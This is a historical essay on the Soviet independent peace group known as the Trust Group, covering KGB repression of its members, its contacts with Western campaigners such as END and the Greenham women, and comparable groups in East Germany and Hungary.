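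Alexander Shatravka, a 32-year-old worker, and Vladimir Mishchenko took the Group's ideas to the Tyumen region of Siberia, where they were harvesting resin. On 13 July they collected fifteen signatures from workers at a timber plant. The police arrested them the next day, and prosecutors charged them with anti-Soviet slander for the petition. The court sent both men to labour camps, Shatravka for three years. He had already spent five years in prisons and a psychiatric hospital for crossing the border into Finland in 1974.

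Shatravka's account of his camp in Kazakhstan reached the Group in August 1984, and Batovrin printed it in the Group for Establishing Trust's *Return Address* (1984), an English-language bulletin. Guards and favoured prisoners beat him for failing to make six nylon nets in an eight-hour shift. Officials threatened him with a new trial if he told other prisoners why he had been imprisoned. On 31 May 1984, after another beating, he stabbed himself in the side. An officer beat him again, then put him in a punishment cell for fifteen days. The Group for Establishing Trust's *Return Address* (1985) reports that a second trial in the camp added two and a half years to his term in February 1985.

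Oleg Radzinsky, a 24-year-old literature teacher, lost his job within days of joining the Group. The KGB arrested him on 26 October 1982, two weeks after he had proposed a worldwide ten minutes of silence for peace on New Year's Day, and held him for almost a year before his trial on 13 October 1983. According to the Group's report of the trial, the prosecution relied on an unpublished short story and an unfinished script, which he had shown to his wife and his best friend, and on remarks that people claimed to remember. One witness recalled in detail what a girl in glasses had told him about Radzinsky five years earlier, but when the girl was summoned to court, she could not remember it. The court sentenced Radzinsky to a year in prison and five years of exile. The Group's 1985 bulletin put the exile at four years and reported that he had fallen seriously ill with tuberculosis in Siberia.

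On the morning of that trial the police picked up members who had come to support him, among them Olga Medvedkova, a geographer and Medvedkov's wife. Plain-clothes men drove her and three others across Moscow and locked them in a room until the trial was over. Eight weeks later prosecutors accused her of kicking and scratching a policeman on the day of the trial, an offence that carried up to three years. At her own trial on 23 March 1984 she said she had been sitting on a bench in the police station reading a novel by Kurt Vonnegut. The judge repeatedly stopped her from explaining why she had gone to the courthouse. The court convicted her but suspended the sentence.

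In August 1984 the Group planned a march through the suburbs of Moscow, and about 400 people said they wanted to come. On 3 August police detained 36 organisers as they gathered at the Fleishgakkers' home, and on 8 August they detained nearly 50 people on their way to a Hiroshima seminar there. According to the bulletin, officers demanded that those detained on 8 August sign a pledge not to commemorate Hiroshima Day, and nobody did. Most people went home after interrogation, but the KGB later put one of them, Kirill Popov, in a psychiatric hospital. In 1986 it did the same to another member, Nina Kovalenko.

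Gordeeva, in Posle, counts six convictions. That figure cannot include all the fifteen-day terms, because at least four members served one. The Group's more dramatic claims are harder to judge. In September 1982 a wheel came off the Medvedkovs' car in traffic, and the members concluded that the KGB had loosened it. They also reported that a truck driver had tried to run down the physicist Viktor Blok and his small son, but gave the date as 8 June in one account and 21 June in another. The KGB certainly followed the members everywhere, and that would have been enough to make an accident look like an attempt on their lives.

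### How each method served the state

The state could hardly prosecute people for doing what Article 69 required, so it usually charged them with something else. KGB officers told Medvedkova that the criminal code was big and that they would find an article in it for her. Charges of swearing or hooliganism needed only a policeman's word and made the accused look disreputable. Reitman knew the three men jailed for swearing and had never heard any of them swear.

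House arrest left no record. When Fleishgakker complained that the police had held him for five hours on election day to stop him from voting, the prosecutor's office replied that he had never been at that police station. House arrest could last for a day or a month. It often coincided with a foreign march, a press conference or an anniversary, keeping members away from the people whose attention protected them.

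The authorities could also easily have members dismissed from their jobs, which exposed them to prosecution, because an adult without a job could be charged with parasitism. The physicist Valery Godyak lost his university post. The police later detained him for five hours because he refused to say where he worked, knowing they would have him sacked. He then lost a job as a night watchman after KGB agents visited his employer. Fleishgakker had taught private pupils for three years and paid tax on his fees until the finance office stopped dealing with him, which left him officially unemployed.

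Psychiatric confinement required neither a trial nor a fixed term, treated a person's arguments as symptoms, and left a medical file. In December 1982 a psychiatrist came to Batovrin's flat and told him to report to a hospital again, adding that he might as well come voluntarily, since he would never get away from them. But confining a healthy artist caused an outcry abroad, which may explain why Batovrin got out after a month while Shatravka, a labourer with few foreign friends, was sent to Kazakhstan.

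The state gained most from letting activists emigrate. It did not have to guard an emigrant, he could no longer collect signatures in Moscow, and his departure supported the claim that he had only wanted to leave. The authorities let Mikhail Ostrovsky and his wife go on 9 July 1982, five weeks after the group was founded, when threats had already nearly stopped his activity. That month they also promised the Fleishgakkers a visa, then withdrew it. Two years later the authorities pressed them to leave, and they went in November 1984.

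The KGB could use conscription to remove a young man without any political charge. Nikolai Khramov, a student, had an exemption for poor eyesight, but he was due at his draft board, where friends expected him to refuse service. Three days before that date, agents seized him in the street and flew him to a base in the Far East. The army arrested him when he refused to hold a weapon, but discharged him after four months because of his eyesight.

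Members knew that prison could also change what people said. In December 1983, after an open letter appeared in Radzinsky's name, nine of them asked the world to disregard anything they might write in custody that contradicted their present beliefs.

### How many people there were

The Group reported 38 signatures on the day of the press conference, 170 a month later and about 900 when it stopped counting in the winter of 1982–83. But when the KGB searched Godyak's flat on 20 July 1982, sixteen days after the total of 170, it took a list of about 100 names that the Group described as complete up to that day. The earlier total may have included people whose names had not reached Godyak, or it may have been too high. KGB agents pressed nearly everyone on the list to withdraw and, by their own account, persuaded no more than 25.

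Even 900 signatures meant only one Soviet citizen in 300,000. In October 1982 members wrote that around a thousand people had supported them openly and that they were the largest independent movement in the country, which may have been true, since there were so few others. By September 1983 they were claiming thousands of adherents, and exiles claimed that 2,000 people were active that year. Nobody could check these figures. The papers show about fifteen people who signed appeals with their addresses, some dozens who risked arrest by coming to seminars, and a few hundred who would sign something or might join a march.

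The branches outside Moscow were small. Seven people, apparently including two married couples, signed the Odessa group's founding statement. They wanted to declare the Black Sea a sea of trust and to make nuclear-free zones of Odessa and Maryland, the state where its sister city Baltimore is located. In Novosibirsk, a Siberian city with a large scientific settlement, a nuclear physicist was the only person to sign the first appeal, in July 1982. His proposals included an international study of UFO sightings. Seven people signed the next appeal a year later. In Rybinsk the movement consisted of one historian, Lev Moshinsky, who went on hunger strike for three days and spent some of that time in the local newspaper's office, urging its staff to write about nuclear testing.

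Younger people held the biggest independent peace gatherings in Moscow. In early summer 1983, a hippie group called Independent Initiative, separate from the Trust Group, handed out leaflets in a park against the death penalty and the war in Afghanistan. Police detained many of those present, and one founder, Yuri Popov, spent years in a psychiatric hospital. According to Batovrin's bulletin, Independent Initiative organised a rally in memory of John Lennon in December 1984, where several hundred people gathered and police detained about 150. Gordeeva writes that Beatles fans organised these rallies and that an activist handed out leaflets among them, so much of the crowd may have come for Lennon.

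When an interviewer asked Batovrin why the group was so small, he replied that if the leaders of the Soviet Peace Committee were in prison and psychiatric hospitals, it too would probably have about fifteen members. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes small numbers as proof of indifference, but nobody was able to find out whether millions would have joined if they could.

### Did they only want to leave?

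By July 1982, Western correspondents in Moscow were saying that the Group was a device for getting exit visas. The KGB said so too, and added that the people who wanted the visas were Jews. Many members were indeed refuseniks, Soviet citizens (mostly Jews) whom the authorities had refused permission to emigrate. At least seven of the sixteen who signed the letter to the Quakers had applied to leave. Medvedkov had lost his laboratory after he applied to go to Israel in 1981, and Reitman had been waiting since 1979. Their theories sometimes served their interest in emigrating. One of Reitman's models purported to show, partly from the history of Tsarist Russia, that freedom to emigrate makes war less likely.

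Asked whether all the members were Jewish refuseniks who would forget about peace once they had crossed the border, Reitman gave the most honest answer: "In part, yes." He admitted to his friend that he would not have joined had he not been a refusenik, because five years earlier he would have feared for his academic post. People who had already lost their careers risked less by speaking out. When he joined, emigration mattered more to him than peace, but that had since reversed, and in August 1982 he asked the emigration office to postpone his application so that he could finish his research. Rozenoer announced that he was giving up his application altogether.

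The KGB's conduct supports him to some extent. Its agents told several members that they could emigrate if they left the Group. Anatoly Vasilevsky, a refusenik who had signed the appeal, heard on 8 July that his application would succeed if he withdrew his signature, and he refused. Someone who cared only about a visa would have been tempted. But the offer might have been a trick, as Reitman said, and the Ostrovskys' quick departure suggested that making trouble could also produce a visa. Some people no doubt joined for that reason. Gordeeva writes that members' motives ranged from sincere idealism to outright cynicism.

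Group members who had decided to leave the Soviet Union were a poor guide to what its other citizens thought. But their wish to emigrate had no bearing on the merits of a missile freeze, and Shatravka's application to emigrate in May 1982 did not shorten his years in a camp. The objection about emigration also applies less well to later members. When participation became a little less dangerous, people with no wish to leave joined, and some members who did emigrate kept working for the Group.

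### Exile, revival and dissolution

Batovrin, one of the emigrants, published three issues of the bulletin *Return Address: Moscow* in New York from September 1984, reporting arrests, printing documents and asking readers to write to the Soviet authorities on prisoners' behalf. In Moscow, others took the emigrants' places. Yuri Kiselev, an artist who had lost both legs and had led an unofficial organisation for disabled people, joined the coordinating committee after the Fleishgakkers left. Blok, Khronopulo and the mathematician Boris Kalyuzhny, who had withdrawn under pressure in January 1984, came back and started seminars in their home town outside Moscow.

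The police left some of the Group's activities alone. In October 1984 Reitman opened an exhibition on nuclear war in his flat. It ran until the end of the month and drew visitors from other cities. From late November the physicist Alexei Lusnikov and his wife Olga ran a peace centre in their flat, with a small library, an English club on Tuesdays, and talks on nuclear winter, Gandhi, Tolstoy and converting arms factories to civilian use. By then the Group had become bolder about policy. The 1984 bulletin includes its proposal that both superpowers withdraw their armed forces from all other countries. For the Soviet Union this would have meant leaving Afghanistan and Eastern Europe, though the proposal did not mention either.

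The Iofe Center's *Group "Trust" ("Movement for the establishment of trust between East and West")*, a summary by a Russian archive, describes the Group's last years. On 6 June 1987 members announced a "Declaration of Principles". A 1982 declaration with the same title had concerned disarmament, dialogue and the good intentions of both sides. The Group now campaigned for the immediate withdrawal of Soviet troops from Afghanistan, an end to military-patriotic education in schools, and a civilian alternative to conscription. Its members held demonstrations, helped people who refused to serve, and published a monthly newsletter, *Day by Day*, from 1987 to 1989. The Group had branches in Leningrad, Kuibyshev, Lvov and Riga.

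The Group broke up faster under freer conditions than it had under pressure from the KGB. While any independent activity was a crime, a refusenik physicist and a young pacifist could share a seminar, but in 1987 they could choose between causes. That year Evgenia Debryanskaya, an editor of the newsletter, helped found the seminar Democracy and Humanism, which led to an openly political party, the Democratic Union, in May 1988. In December 1987 the Moscow group split over how moderate to be. The moderates formed their own group, which collapsed when its leaders, the Krivovs, emigrated the following October. On 3 May 1989 Debryanskaya, Khramov and a colleague announced the Radical Association for Peace and Freedom, and many of the remaining members joined it or the Democratic Union.

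### What it changed

By April 1983 Reitman thought he could already see results. Both governments were talking more about trust, and Yuri Zhukov had gone on television to encourage peace initiatives independent of his committee, including private petitions. Shatravka and Mishchenko were in custody at the time for collecting signatures. "Trust" was a common word in East-West diplomacy before the Group adopted it. European governments had been negotiating confidence-building measures at Madrid, which is why the Group wrote to them there.

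The official peace organisations borrowed from the Group in 1987, which is stronger evidence because they had known its ideas for five years. But they did so only after the leadership had changed course, so the borrowing does not show that the Group had changed anyone's mind in the government. The Group had also asked for a freeze on intermediate-range missiles and for withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy its intermediate-range missiles and withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989, but nothing in the Group's papers or in Gordeeva's history connects either decision to the Group's activity.

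The state was slow to stop punishing the Group's members. The Iofe Center has a document from May 1988 protesting a decision to expel a member called Yermolaeva from her Leningrad school because she had demonstrated against a pacifist's trial. No one has been able to show that the Group affected Soviet arms policy. Its influence on unofficial activists is easier to trace. According to Gordeeva, it was the only group whose members acted openly throughout 1982 to 1987 and could organise street actions. The informal groups and former dissidents of 1987 took over its methods and much of its agenda, including the right to refuse military service.

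## Western campaigners between the committee and the independents

Foreign visitors could give the Trust Group publicity and moral support, but they needed Soviet visas, and the surest way to get one was to agree to meet the official Peace Committee. The authorities often refused to readmit people who had visited the independents. Campaigners who stayed away from the independents kept their access, but gave critics at home another reason to call them one-sided. Ann Pettitt, who had helped start the women's protest at Greenham Common, thought CND and the Quakers had taken the committee for their "counterparts". She wrote in a memoir, quoted in Barnett's *From Greenham Common to Red Square* (2022), that her own true counterparts were the Trust Group.

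### Détente from below

Governments had pursued détente through summits and treaties, but END wanted citizens to ease tension themselves. Its Appeal of April 1980 called on churches, universities, trade unions, women's organisations and individuals in both halves of Europe to deal with one another directly and disregard the limits their states imposed. It urged them to act as if a united and neutral Europe already existed, and to be loyal "not to 'East' or 'West', but to each other". Burke (2004), in *European Nuclear Disarmament*, describes the British group as founded to further the Appeal's aims.

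E. P. Thompson supplied much of the theory, which he called exterminism. He thought the arms race was irrational and heading for catastrophe, and that it mattered much more than the difference between the two political systems. The Appeal treated the loss of civil liberties as a result of militarisation. END thought mutual enmity kept militarisation going, and that if enough people made friends across the border, the enmity would weaken and citizens on both sides would press their governments to disarm. Pettitt expected hawkish policies to lose some support once people went to Moscow and met ordinary Russians. In 1987 she edited *D.I.Y. Détente*, a handbook that advised tourists to skip some of the organised excursions and eat in public cafeterias. Kaldor, in *When peace invaded the East*, recalls that hundreds of people from the peace and green movements travelled to Eastern Europe in the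 1980s and built links with independent groups there. She edited END's journal, so she was describing her own side's work.

The strategy relied in the same way on people in very different positions. A Briton who came home from Moscow less afraid of Russians could march or vote accordingly, but a Muscovite who had stopped fearing the British could not press her government in these ways. Mikhail Ostrovsky of the Trust Group said after he emigrated that peace and human rights were inseparable in the Soviet Union, because only people with rights could struggle for peace. If he was right, the Soviet system had to change before détente from below could fully work there, whereas END hoped détente would help to change the system.

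### One marcher's visit, July 1982

About 300 Scandinavians marched through Moscow in July 1982, but only one person from the march, Danielle Grunberg, visited the Trust Group. Grunberg was a half-Danish theatre director from Somerset whose sponsors included END and CND. Jean Stead of the Guardian and a Dutch journalist, Cees van der Vel, went with her. Stead and Grunberg found ten KGB men on guard in cars outside the flat where five members were living together for safety. The KGB had told the five to go no further than the end of the road. Olga Medvedkova, whose husband was in jail, spoke for them. They said they were grateful for the interest of the Voice of America, the American government's radio station, and Stead thought this strangely naive. They wrote out a list of fifteen members for Grunberg, marking nine of them "followed", "serch" or "arest", and gave her a declaration asking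 the marchers to raise their voices against the repression.

The march's leaders had considered meeting the group themselves. Eva Nordland, an Oslo sociologist who had initiated the march, suggested it, and members of the Peace Committee told her it might be possible, but the meeting never happened. The women were tired and short of time, and their priority was to stay neutral on everything except banning nuclear weapons. They had also agreed with their hosts that each side would respect the other's wishes. The Norwegians went home suspecting that anti-Soviet organisations might be using the group without its knowledge. Stead thought they were wrong not to meet the group, whose members told her they were disappointed but understood.

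The visit may have led to tighter controls on the other marchers. Stead told the committee about it, and one of the march's leaders said that the Soviet attitude changed completely from that day. Men stood guard in the hotel foyer, on station platforms and inside the trains. Officials held women flying in to join the march for three hours while they searched the luggage, and in Minsk they stopped three young pacifists from joining. Stead could not tell whether the KGB or the committee had ordered this. If her visit was the cause, a decision by three people reduced the freedom of 300, which is a reason to judge the leaders' caution less harshly than she did.

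### The argument in END

END's supporters had doubts about the Trust Group before anyone met it. They had heard of it in June through the Western press, and sometimes through sources hostile to the peace movement, and several of its founders were refuseniks. In its pamphlet, END admitted that this fitted a familiar pattern, in which Cold War propagandists used a few dissidents to embarrass Moscow and divide the Western movement. But it pointed out that an unofficial group could hardly make itself known except through the foreign press. And if the authorities had ignored the group, propagandists would have had no scandal to exploit.

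The pamphlet discussed whether Western movements should talk only to official committees, only to independents, or to anyone who wanted to talk. END favoured talking to anyone, so long as the terms were honest. It did not settle whether campaigners should boycott the Soviet committee until the state let unofficial groups work, or whether a boycott would mean taking part in Cold War rivalry.

It also asked whether protesting about the arrests was interference in Soviet affairs. CND had addressed this in its press release of 20 July 1982 by likening the protest to an earlier one to Turkey, a NATO member that was trying the leaders of the Turkish Peace Association. END called the Turkish case the worst repression of peace workers anywhere at the time. Pairing the two cases let the campaigners condemn Moscow without appearing to side with NATO. In the United States, groups including the War Resisters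 League and Greenpeace told Brezhnev that the detentions contradicted the Soviet claim to be "peace-loving".

### A fourth visitor, May 1983

Ann Pettitt and Karmen Cutler organised the 1981 march from Cardiff to Greenham Common under the name Women for Life on Earth. Onlookers at protests sometimes shouted at them to go and tell it to the Russians. In May 1983 they went to the Soviet Union with Jean McCollister, who had already met the Trust Group. Pettitt thought they had to see the Peace Committee to be sure of getting visas. The committee had the meeting filmed for broadcast, hoping to show that Soviet defence policy had popular support abroad.

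The three women brought a fourth visitor and introduced her as Olga Medvedkova of the Trust Group. Oleg Khakhardin, the committee's vice-chairman, angrily called her a criminal. He left the meeting, and so did she. Pettitt wrote in END's journal that the others went on to discuss a larger visit planned for September, and the need for free time and free contacts if the British public was to believe the message the women brought back.

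They had also picnicked with the Trust Group, displaying posters from the Soviet Women's Committee that Pettitt thought were obviously not meant for Soviet citizens. Several men tried to hide behind the trees, some speaking into radios. When the women left the country, border guards searched them and confiscated a diary and their notes of meetings with the group. Cutler said that when they got home, Bruce Kent, CND's general secretary, "really went to town on us". CND had recently begun sponsoring delegations to the Soviet committee, so it had reason to dislike an ambush.

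The two women planned a seventeen-day visit to the Soviet Union in September for thirty people, and appealed for £15,000. The Soviet authorities refused permission. On 5 September, four days after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Cutler wrote to the Soviet Women's Committee that the British press was using the disaster to inflame anti-Soviet feeling. She suggested that the visit could help, provided the women were seen to be independent of the Soviet state. The authorities eventually gave most of the group visas, and they travelled in smaller groups during 1983 and 1984. Pettitt did not get a visa, and Cutler could go only to Moscow and Leningrad. Meeting the independents had delayed the group's access and severely restricted its organisers' access, but it had not ended contact. One later visitor, Caroline Westgate, heard a committee member, Sergei Stepanov, say privately that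 perhaps there was something in what the Trust Group said.

### What the newspapers made of it

The women hoped the trip would rid them of the label "Moscow stooges". On the flight out they happened to meet the Moscow correspondents of The Times, the Observer and the New York Times. The first report in The Times, on 20 May, still described "the now conventional Greenham Common uniform" of T-shirt, anorak and cropped hair, though it also quoted the women as refusing to be "foisted off" with an organised tour. After the row in the committee room, the paper printed a photograph of them collecting signatures from Soviet women. The Daily Mail, which had little sympathy for disarmers, reported the airport search fairly evenly. The Daily Telegraph covered the "unusual row" and explained how the KGB had harassed the Trust Group.

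Barnett concludes that the women got favourable coverage only once they had embarrassed the Soviet government, and that the papers' main aim was still to criticise the Soviet Union. The Trust Group had the same complaint. Sergei Batovrin told END's journal that Western journalists were more interested in the harassment of the group than in its ideas. Other members told Spencer that journalists treated their situation as a reason to mistrust the Soviet government, although the group's whole programme was meant to create trust.

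The rest of the peace movement did not get this better coverage. Before Medvedkova's trial in 1984, the Telegraph wrote that her group had appealed "largely unsuccessfully" to Western peace movements, including CND, although Pettitt and her friends were campaigning for her at the time. Other campaigners gave the paper some grounds for this claim. Jack Sheppard of Pensioners for Peace wrote to the Guardian that the women's "brash behaviour" in the Soviet Union could do as much harm as anti-Soviet speeches by Western politicians. In another letter, Women for World Disarmament wondered how Medvedkova could refuse to support a Moscow rally of 800,000, the committee's inflated figure. One of the letter's two signatories was Eileen Bernal, a communist who had been influential in the World Peace Council.

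Barnett reads particular articles closely but does not count them, and he relies partly on interviews that Pettitt and Cutler gave in 2018. This is reasonable evidence of what newspapers printed, but it does not show whether their readers thought better of peace campaigners. Pettitt wrote in CND's magazine that the trip did let the women answer "we've been" when hecklers shouted "tell it to Moscow".

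### The quarrel over human rights

Many dissidents in Eastern Europe distrusted the Western movement, whether it met the official Soviet committee or independent activists. Szulecki (2013), in *Freedom and Peace Are Indivisible*, traces the argument to December 1980, when a Czech philosopher using the pseudonym Václav Racek wrote to Thompson. Racek thought it dangerously naive to ascribe the same exterminist doctrine to both blocs, and compared the peace movement to the appeasers of the 1930s. He believed a disarmament movement made sense only if it also stood up for human rights. Some Western campaigners gave dissidents reason to worry. When the journalist Timothy Garton Ash asked Heinrich Albertz, a senior figure in the West German movement, about the crisis in Poland, Albertz replied that nothing was more important than peace.

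"Anatomy of a Reticence" (1985), by Václav Havel, gives the fullest explanation of why his compatriots kept quiet. Havel was a playwright and a leading member of Charter 77, the Czechoslovak human rights group, and had left prison in 1983 after four years. *A Czech View of the Western Peace Movement* (Wade, 1986) summarises his account. After 37 years of official slogans and compulsory parades and placards, the word "peace" meant nothing to his compatriots, whoever used it. They had no influence over their own country's affairs, let alone the world's. A dissident who endorsed a Western plan for a nuclear-free Europe could lose his job or go to prison, and would look ridiculous to his neighbours and to himself. Complaining about a particular injustice at home made more sense to everyone.

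Havel complained mainly that the Western groups did not treat peace and human rights as inseparable, and that they hardly opposed the Soviet war in Afghanistan, which by his figures had killed a million people and turned three million into refugees. He asked what to think of a European peace movement that was "virtually unaware of the only war being conducted today by a European state". The criticism was unfair to END, which since 1982 had insisted on discussing Afghanistan with the Soviet committee, but fairer to the movement as a whole, whose mass protests had responded to NATO's missiles. END's own campaigning also concentrated on the NATO countries, although its Appeal called on both sides to disarm.

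The two sides disagreed about how peace and political freedom were related. END's Appeal attributed the loss of liberties to the arms race, so removing the weapons should make governments less repressive. Dissidents thought peace depended on the rule of law and democracy inside each country, so a treaty between governments that jailed their critics would do little to secure it. Havel observed that people in the West feared war more than people in his part of Europe did, for whom peace was a goal but not an absolute one. Later events didn't resolve the disagreement, because the Soviet government loosened its controls at home and agreed to destroy its intermediate-range missiles in the same few years.

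Thompson's first reply to Racek was polemical, and the historian Tony Judt later called it a "patronizing dismissal". But Thompson changed his position. In 1983 he wrote that Soviet nuclear policy, whatever its aims, helped to freeze the division of Europe, and that Moscow was waging a cold war against its own people alongside its peace offensive abroad. That April Jaroslav Šabata, a former political prisoner and Charter 77 spokesman, sent him a plan for a democratic, united Europe with a united Germany and no foreign troops in either half of the continent. Thompson agreed enthusiastically, then raised large objections. He feared an "all-encompassing Eurostate", expected the two social systems to remain different, and thought Europe must be demilitarised before the two Germanys reached a settlement. Szulecki finds that END's leaders had by then accepted domestic repression as a proper subject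 for a peace movement, but did not see it as a cause of the danger of war until at least 1986.

The argument continued after the communist governments fell. In March 1990 the historian Norman Stone conceded to a correspondent in the Spectator that Havel did not regard CND as a Soviet conspiracy, but added that, according to Havel, many people in his part of the world did (Stone 1990).

### Who could come to a convention

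At END's conventions, this quarrel became a dispute over whom to invite. Yuri Zhukov's committee could attend the second convention, in West Berlin in May 1983, but not help plan it. Independents could also be welcome, but those from the Soviet Union needed permission to leave from the government that was harassing them. A year earlier the authorities had kept Yuri Medvedkov out of an international geographers' conference in Moscow, his own city. Instead of attending the convention, the Trust Group wrote it an open letter.

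An open invitation therefore favoured officials, who could travel. Turning them away would have been fairer to the independents, but it would have broken END's rule of talking to anyone and risked the contacts that visas depended on. Western activists could still visit people who were not free to travel, and on 13 May The Times reported a secret meeting of peace activists in East Berlin. Ideas also reached the West. A few weeks after Šabata's letter, the convention discussed a peace treaty that would deal with the German question, and in a later article he urged Western campaigners to make their proposal more radical.

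### Western governments and the independents

Politicians who supported the new missiles also spoke up for the Trust Group. Reagan told the United Nations about its troubles within two weeks of the group's founding, and END accused him of using them as propaganda. The group later wrote to Margaret Thatcher about the treatment of protesters in Britain. She told its members that they were wrong to question the arrests of British demonstrators, but that "ordinary people in every country" should be able to voice their opinion on peace and war.

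On 22 May 1984, two months after Medvedkova's trial, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe (the US Helsinki Commission) published the group's papers in English. The book gives about sixty pages to appeals and proposals and another sixty to arrests and harassment, followed by interviews and biographies. Its opening pages make clear that the group wanted both Washington and Moscow to eventually destroy all their nuclear weapons. END had complained that much of the Western press ignored the group's programme, and the commission, whatever its motives, printed it in full.

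Official American sympathy was risky for the group, because Soviet officials were already telling people that it worked for the CIA. But the members could not easily do without that sympathy. Nothing reached them by post, they said, and they learned from the Voice of America that Senator Edward Kennedy had mentioned them at the United Nations disarmament session.

### Whether contact protected the activists

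The Trust Group asked for visitors, and in July 1982 it told the American Quakers that personal contacts from abroad were the key to its morale and that international solidarity had already won some victories. END thought foreign protests might have prompted Batovrin's release from psychiatric hospital that September. After their trip in May 1983, Pettitt and Cutler's group reported that protests had improved Oleg Radzinsky's treatment in custody. They claimed that lobbying before his trial would "make the difference between freedom and prison for him", but in October the court sent him to prison.

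Medvedkova's appearance in front of the committee's cameras very likely made the authorities angrier with her, but the KGB had been watching her since the summer of 1982, when, she said, eight men followed her to the shops. Her friends saw her prosecution that December as punishment for the appearance, and The Times called it revenge. That may be part of the explanation, but there are others. The charge concerned the day of Radzinsky's trial, and prosecutors brought it almost seven months after she had embarrassed Khakhardin. Spencer, who had visited her two weeks before the arrest, wrote that some observers expected more repression at home once the arms talks had failed.

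It also made Medvedkova's name known to British newspaper readers, which helped when she needed defending. Sarah Hipperson of Greenham Common and four other women went to the Soviet embassy in London and refused to leave, and the police carried them out feet first. On 5 February 1984, 70 to 80 people protested outside the embassy. Campaigners also protested in Paris, and Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, received a briefing on the group. Richard Owen wrote in The Times that Medvedkova would almost certainly get three years' hard labour, but that the Kremlin might prefer to leave her alone because both Mrs Thatcher and the Greenham women supported her.

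The court convicted her in March and suspended the sentence. A British visitor that spring found that the group was convinced Western intervention had made a great difference, and the historian Lawrence Wittner also credits the campaign. Barnett thinks the claim still needs investigating. Radzinsky also had foreign supporters but went to prison, so publicity did not reliably protect defendants. Alexander Shatravka, who was far less well known abroad, fared worse than both, but he had also been in prison before. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of publicity from the other differences between the defendants.

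Western activists kept visiting the Medvedkovs and exchanging information with them for another two and a half years. In September 1986 the authorities gave the couple the exit visas they had applied for in 1981. Barnett describes this as a form of deportation.

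## Independent peace groups elsewhere in the bloc

The Trust Group met in private flats and had no institution behind it. Independent peace campaigners in East Germany, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Soviet Kazakhstan worked under different conditions. Comparing them helps show how much depended on protection, timing and what a group asked for.

| Movement | Protection | Demands at home | State's response | Result |
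|---|---|---|---|---|
| East German peace groups, from 1980 | Protestant churches | Talks on conscription and military lessons in schools; foreign troops out of both Germanies | Short detentions, a ban on the badge | No change in the law; groups carried on inside the churches |
| Dialogue, Hungary, 1982–83 | None | A role alongside the official peace council | Pressure from the council, the youth organisation and the police | Almost finished by August 1983 |
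| Charter 77, Czechoslovakia, from 1977 | None | Human rights | Long prison terms | Survived, with more influence abroad than at home |
| Freedom and Peace, Poland, from 1985 | Catholic churches, former Solidarity students | A new military oath, civilian service, release of prisoners | Prison terms of up to three and a half years | Parliament granted most of it in 1988 |
| Nevada-Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, from 1989 | The Writers' Union and the republic's leaders | An end to nuclear tests | Little pressure, then concessions | Last test in October 1989, site closed in August 1991 |

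### The East German churches

Protestant parishes in East Germany could hold meetings that the Party did not run. Königswalde, in Saxony, had held church peace seminars since 1973, and by the early 1980s hundreds of young people were attending them, according to the online history *Making peace without arms*. The Robert-Havemann-Gesellschaft, an archive of the East German opposition, reports that schools had by then introduced compulsory military instruction and that the only legal youth association campaigned for peace "against NATO weapons". In November 1980 the churches held their first Peace Decade, ten days of events about peace. The following May a Dresden pastor, Christoph Wonneberger, proposed a law to create a civilian "social peace service". Conscripts who objected to weapons could already join unarmed construction units, but these belonged to the army.

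At the second Peace Decade, in November 1981, young people began to wear a cloth badge with the biblical motto "Swords into Ploughshares". It showed a sculpture by Yevgeny Vuchetich that the Soviet Union had given to the United Nations in 1959. According to German History in Documents and Images, the East German leadership had itself used the image to advertise its peace policy, and the church groups adopted it partly to expose that policy as dishonest. The government hesitated for several months before it formally banned the badge, though police in East Berlin and some other cities were already making people take it off. The Christian Science Monitor's *E. Germany likes peaceniks -- but only in the West* describes the movement as small but unacceptable to the Party "because it is autonomous".

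Robert Havemann, a scientist and dissident, and Rainer Eppelmann, an East Berlin pastor, wrote the Berlin Appeal in December 1981 and published it on 25 January 1982 under the motto "Make Peace without Weapons". About eighty people signed first, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Berlin Appeal* (1982), and some 2,000 in all. Many of the first signatories had ordinary occupations, among them workers, housewives, a mechanic and a locksmith, and several were training as church deacons. The signatories argued that any war in Europe would be nuclear and would kill the people the weapons were supposed to protect while the generals were still alive in their shelters. They asked the country's leaders to discuss military service and military lessons in schools. According to The Press' *Give peace a chance, sing young E. Germans* (1982), they also wanted Soviet troops to leave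 East Germany and NATO troops to leave West Germany.

The police held Eppelmann for two days after the appeal came out in West Germany. Oleg Radzinsky of the Trust Group spent almost a year in custody before his trial, although his boldest proposal was ten minutes of silence. The comparison is rough, since East German leaders also had to consider West German opinion. But Eppelmann was a pastor, and the state negotiated regularly with his church. The church had access to officials and a public audience that no Moscow group could have obtained. After the ban on the badge, church leaders met the state secretary for church affairs, and on Easter Sunday 1982 Protestant congregations heard a report setting out both sides' views.

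Church shelter also let people gather in large numbers. On 13 February 1982, the anniversary of the bombing of Dresden, young people overfilled one of the city's churches for a peace forum, and more than 5,000 then walked in silence to the ruined Church of Our Lady. The Trust Group never managed a gathering of this size. In return, the groups had to put up with their hosts' caution. The Press reports that church leaders from Saxony were booed that month when they said they did not know enough about the Berlin Appeal to discuss it.

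Some official writers also gave the groups political protection. At a meeting in East Berlin in December 1981, writers from East and West passed a resolution supporting all attempts at disarmament, "whether or not they have the blessing of the government in question". According to Peace Magazine's *The Independent Peace Movements in Eastern Europe*, the East German Academy of Art printed a full transcript, and its 3,000 copies sold out at once.

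The government made no concessions on conscription in its new law of 1982, which did not provide for a social peace service and made women between eighteen and fifty liable for service in an emergency. But the church groups survived the ban on their badge. DW's *Churches in the GDR* describes Christians across the country praying for peace and reform, and the prayers at St Nicholas's Church in Leipzig became the starting point for the mass demonstrations of autumn 1989.

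### Dialogue in Hungary

Hungary's independent campaigners had no church behind them and hoped to rely instead on good relations with the official National Peace Council. In November 1981 students at the arts faculty of Budapest University formed a ten-member group to organise a march for disarmament on all sides. Kőszegi and Szent-Iványi, in *The Peace Movement in Eastern Europe*, call this a modest experiment that its members wanted to extend to other universities. The Peace Group for Dialogue formed on 26 June 1982, three weeks after the Trust Group. It wanted to be a bridge between the Western movements and the council, according to Blinken Open Society Archives' *Millions in Europe Speak Out for Peace. What Do You Do?* (2022).

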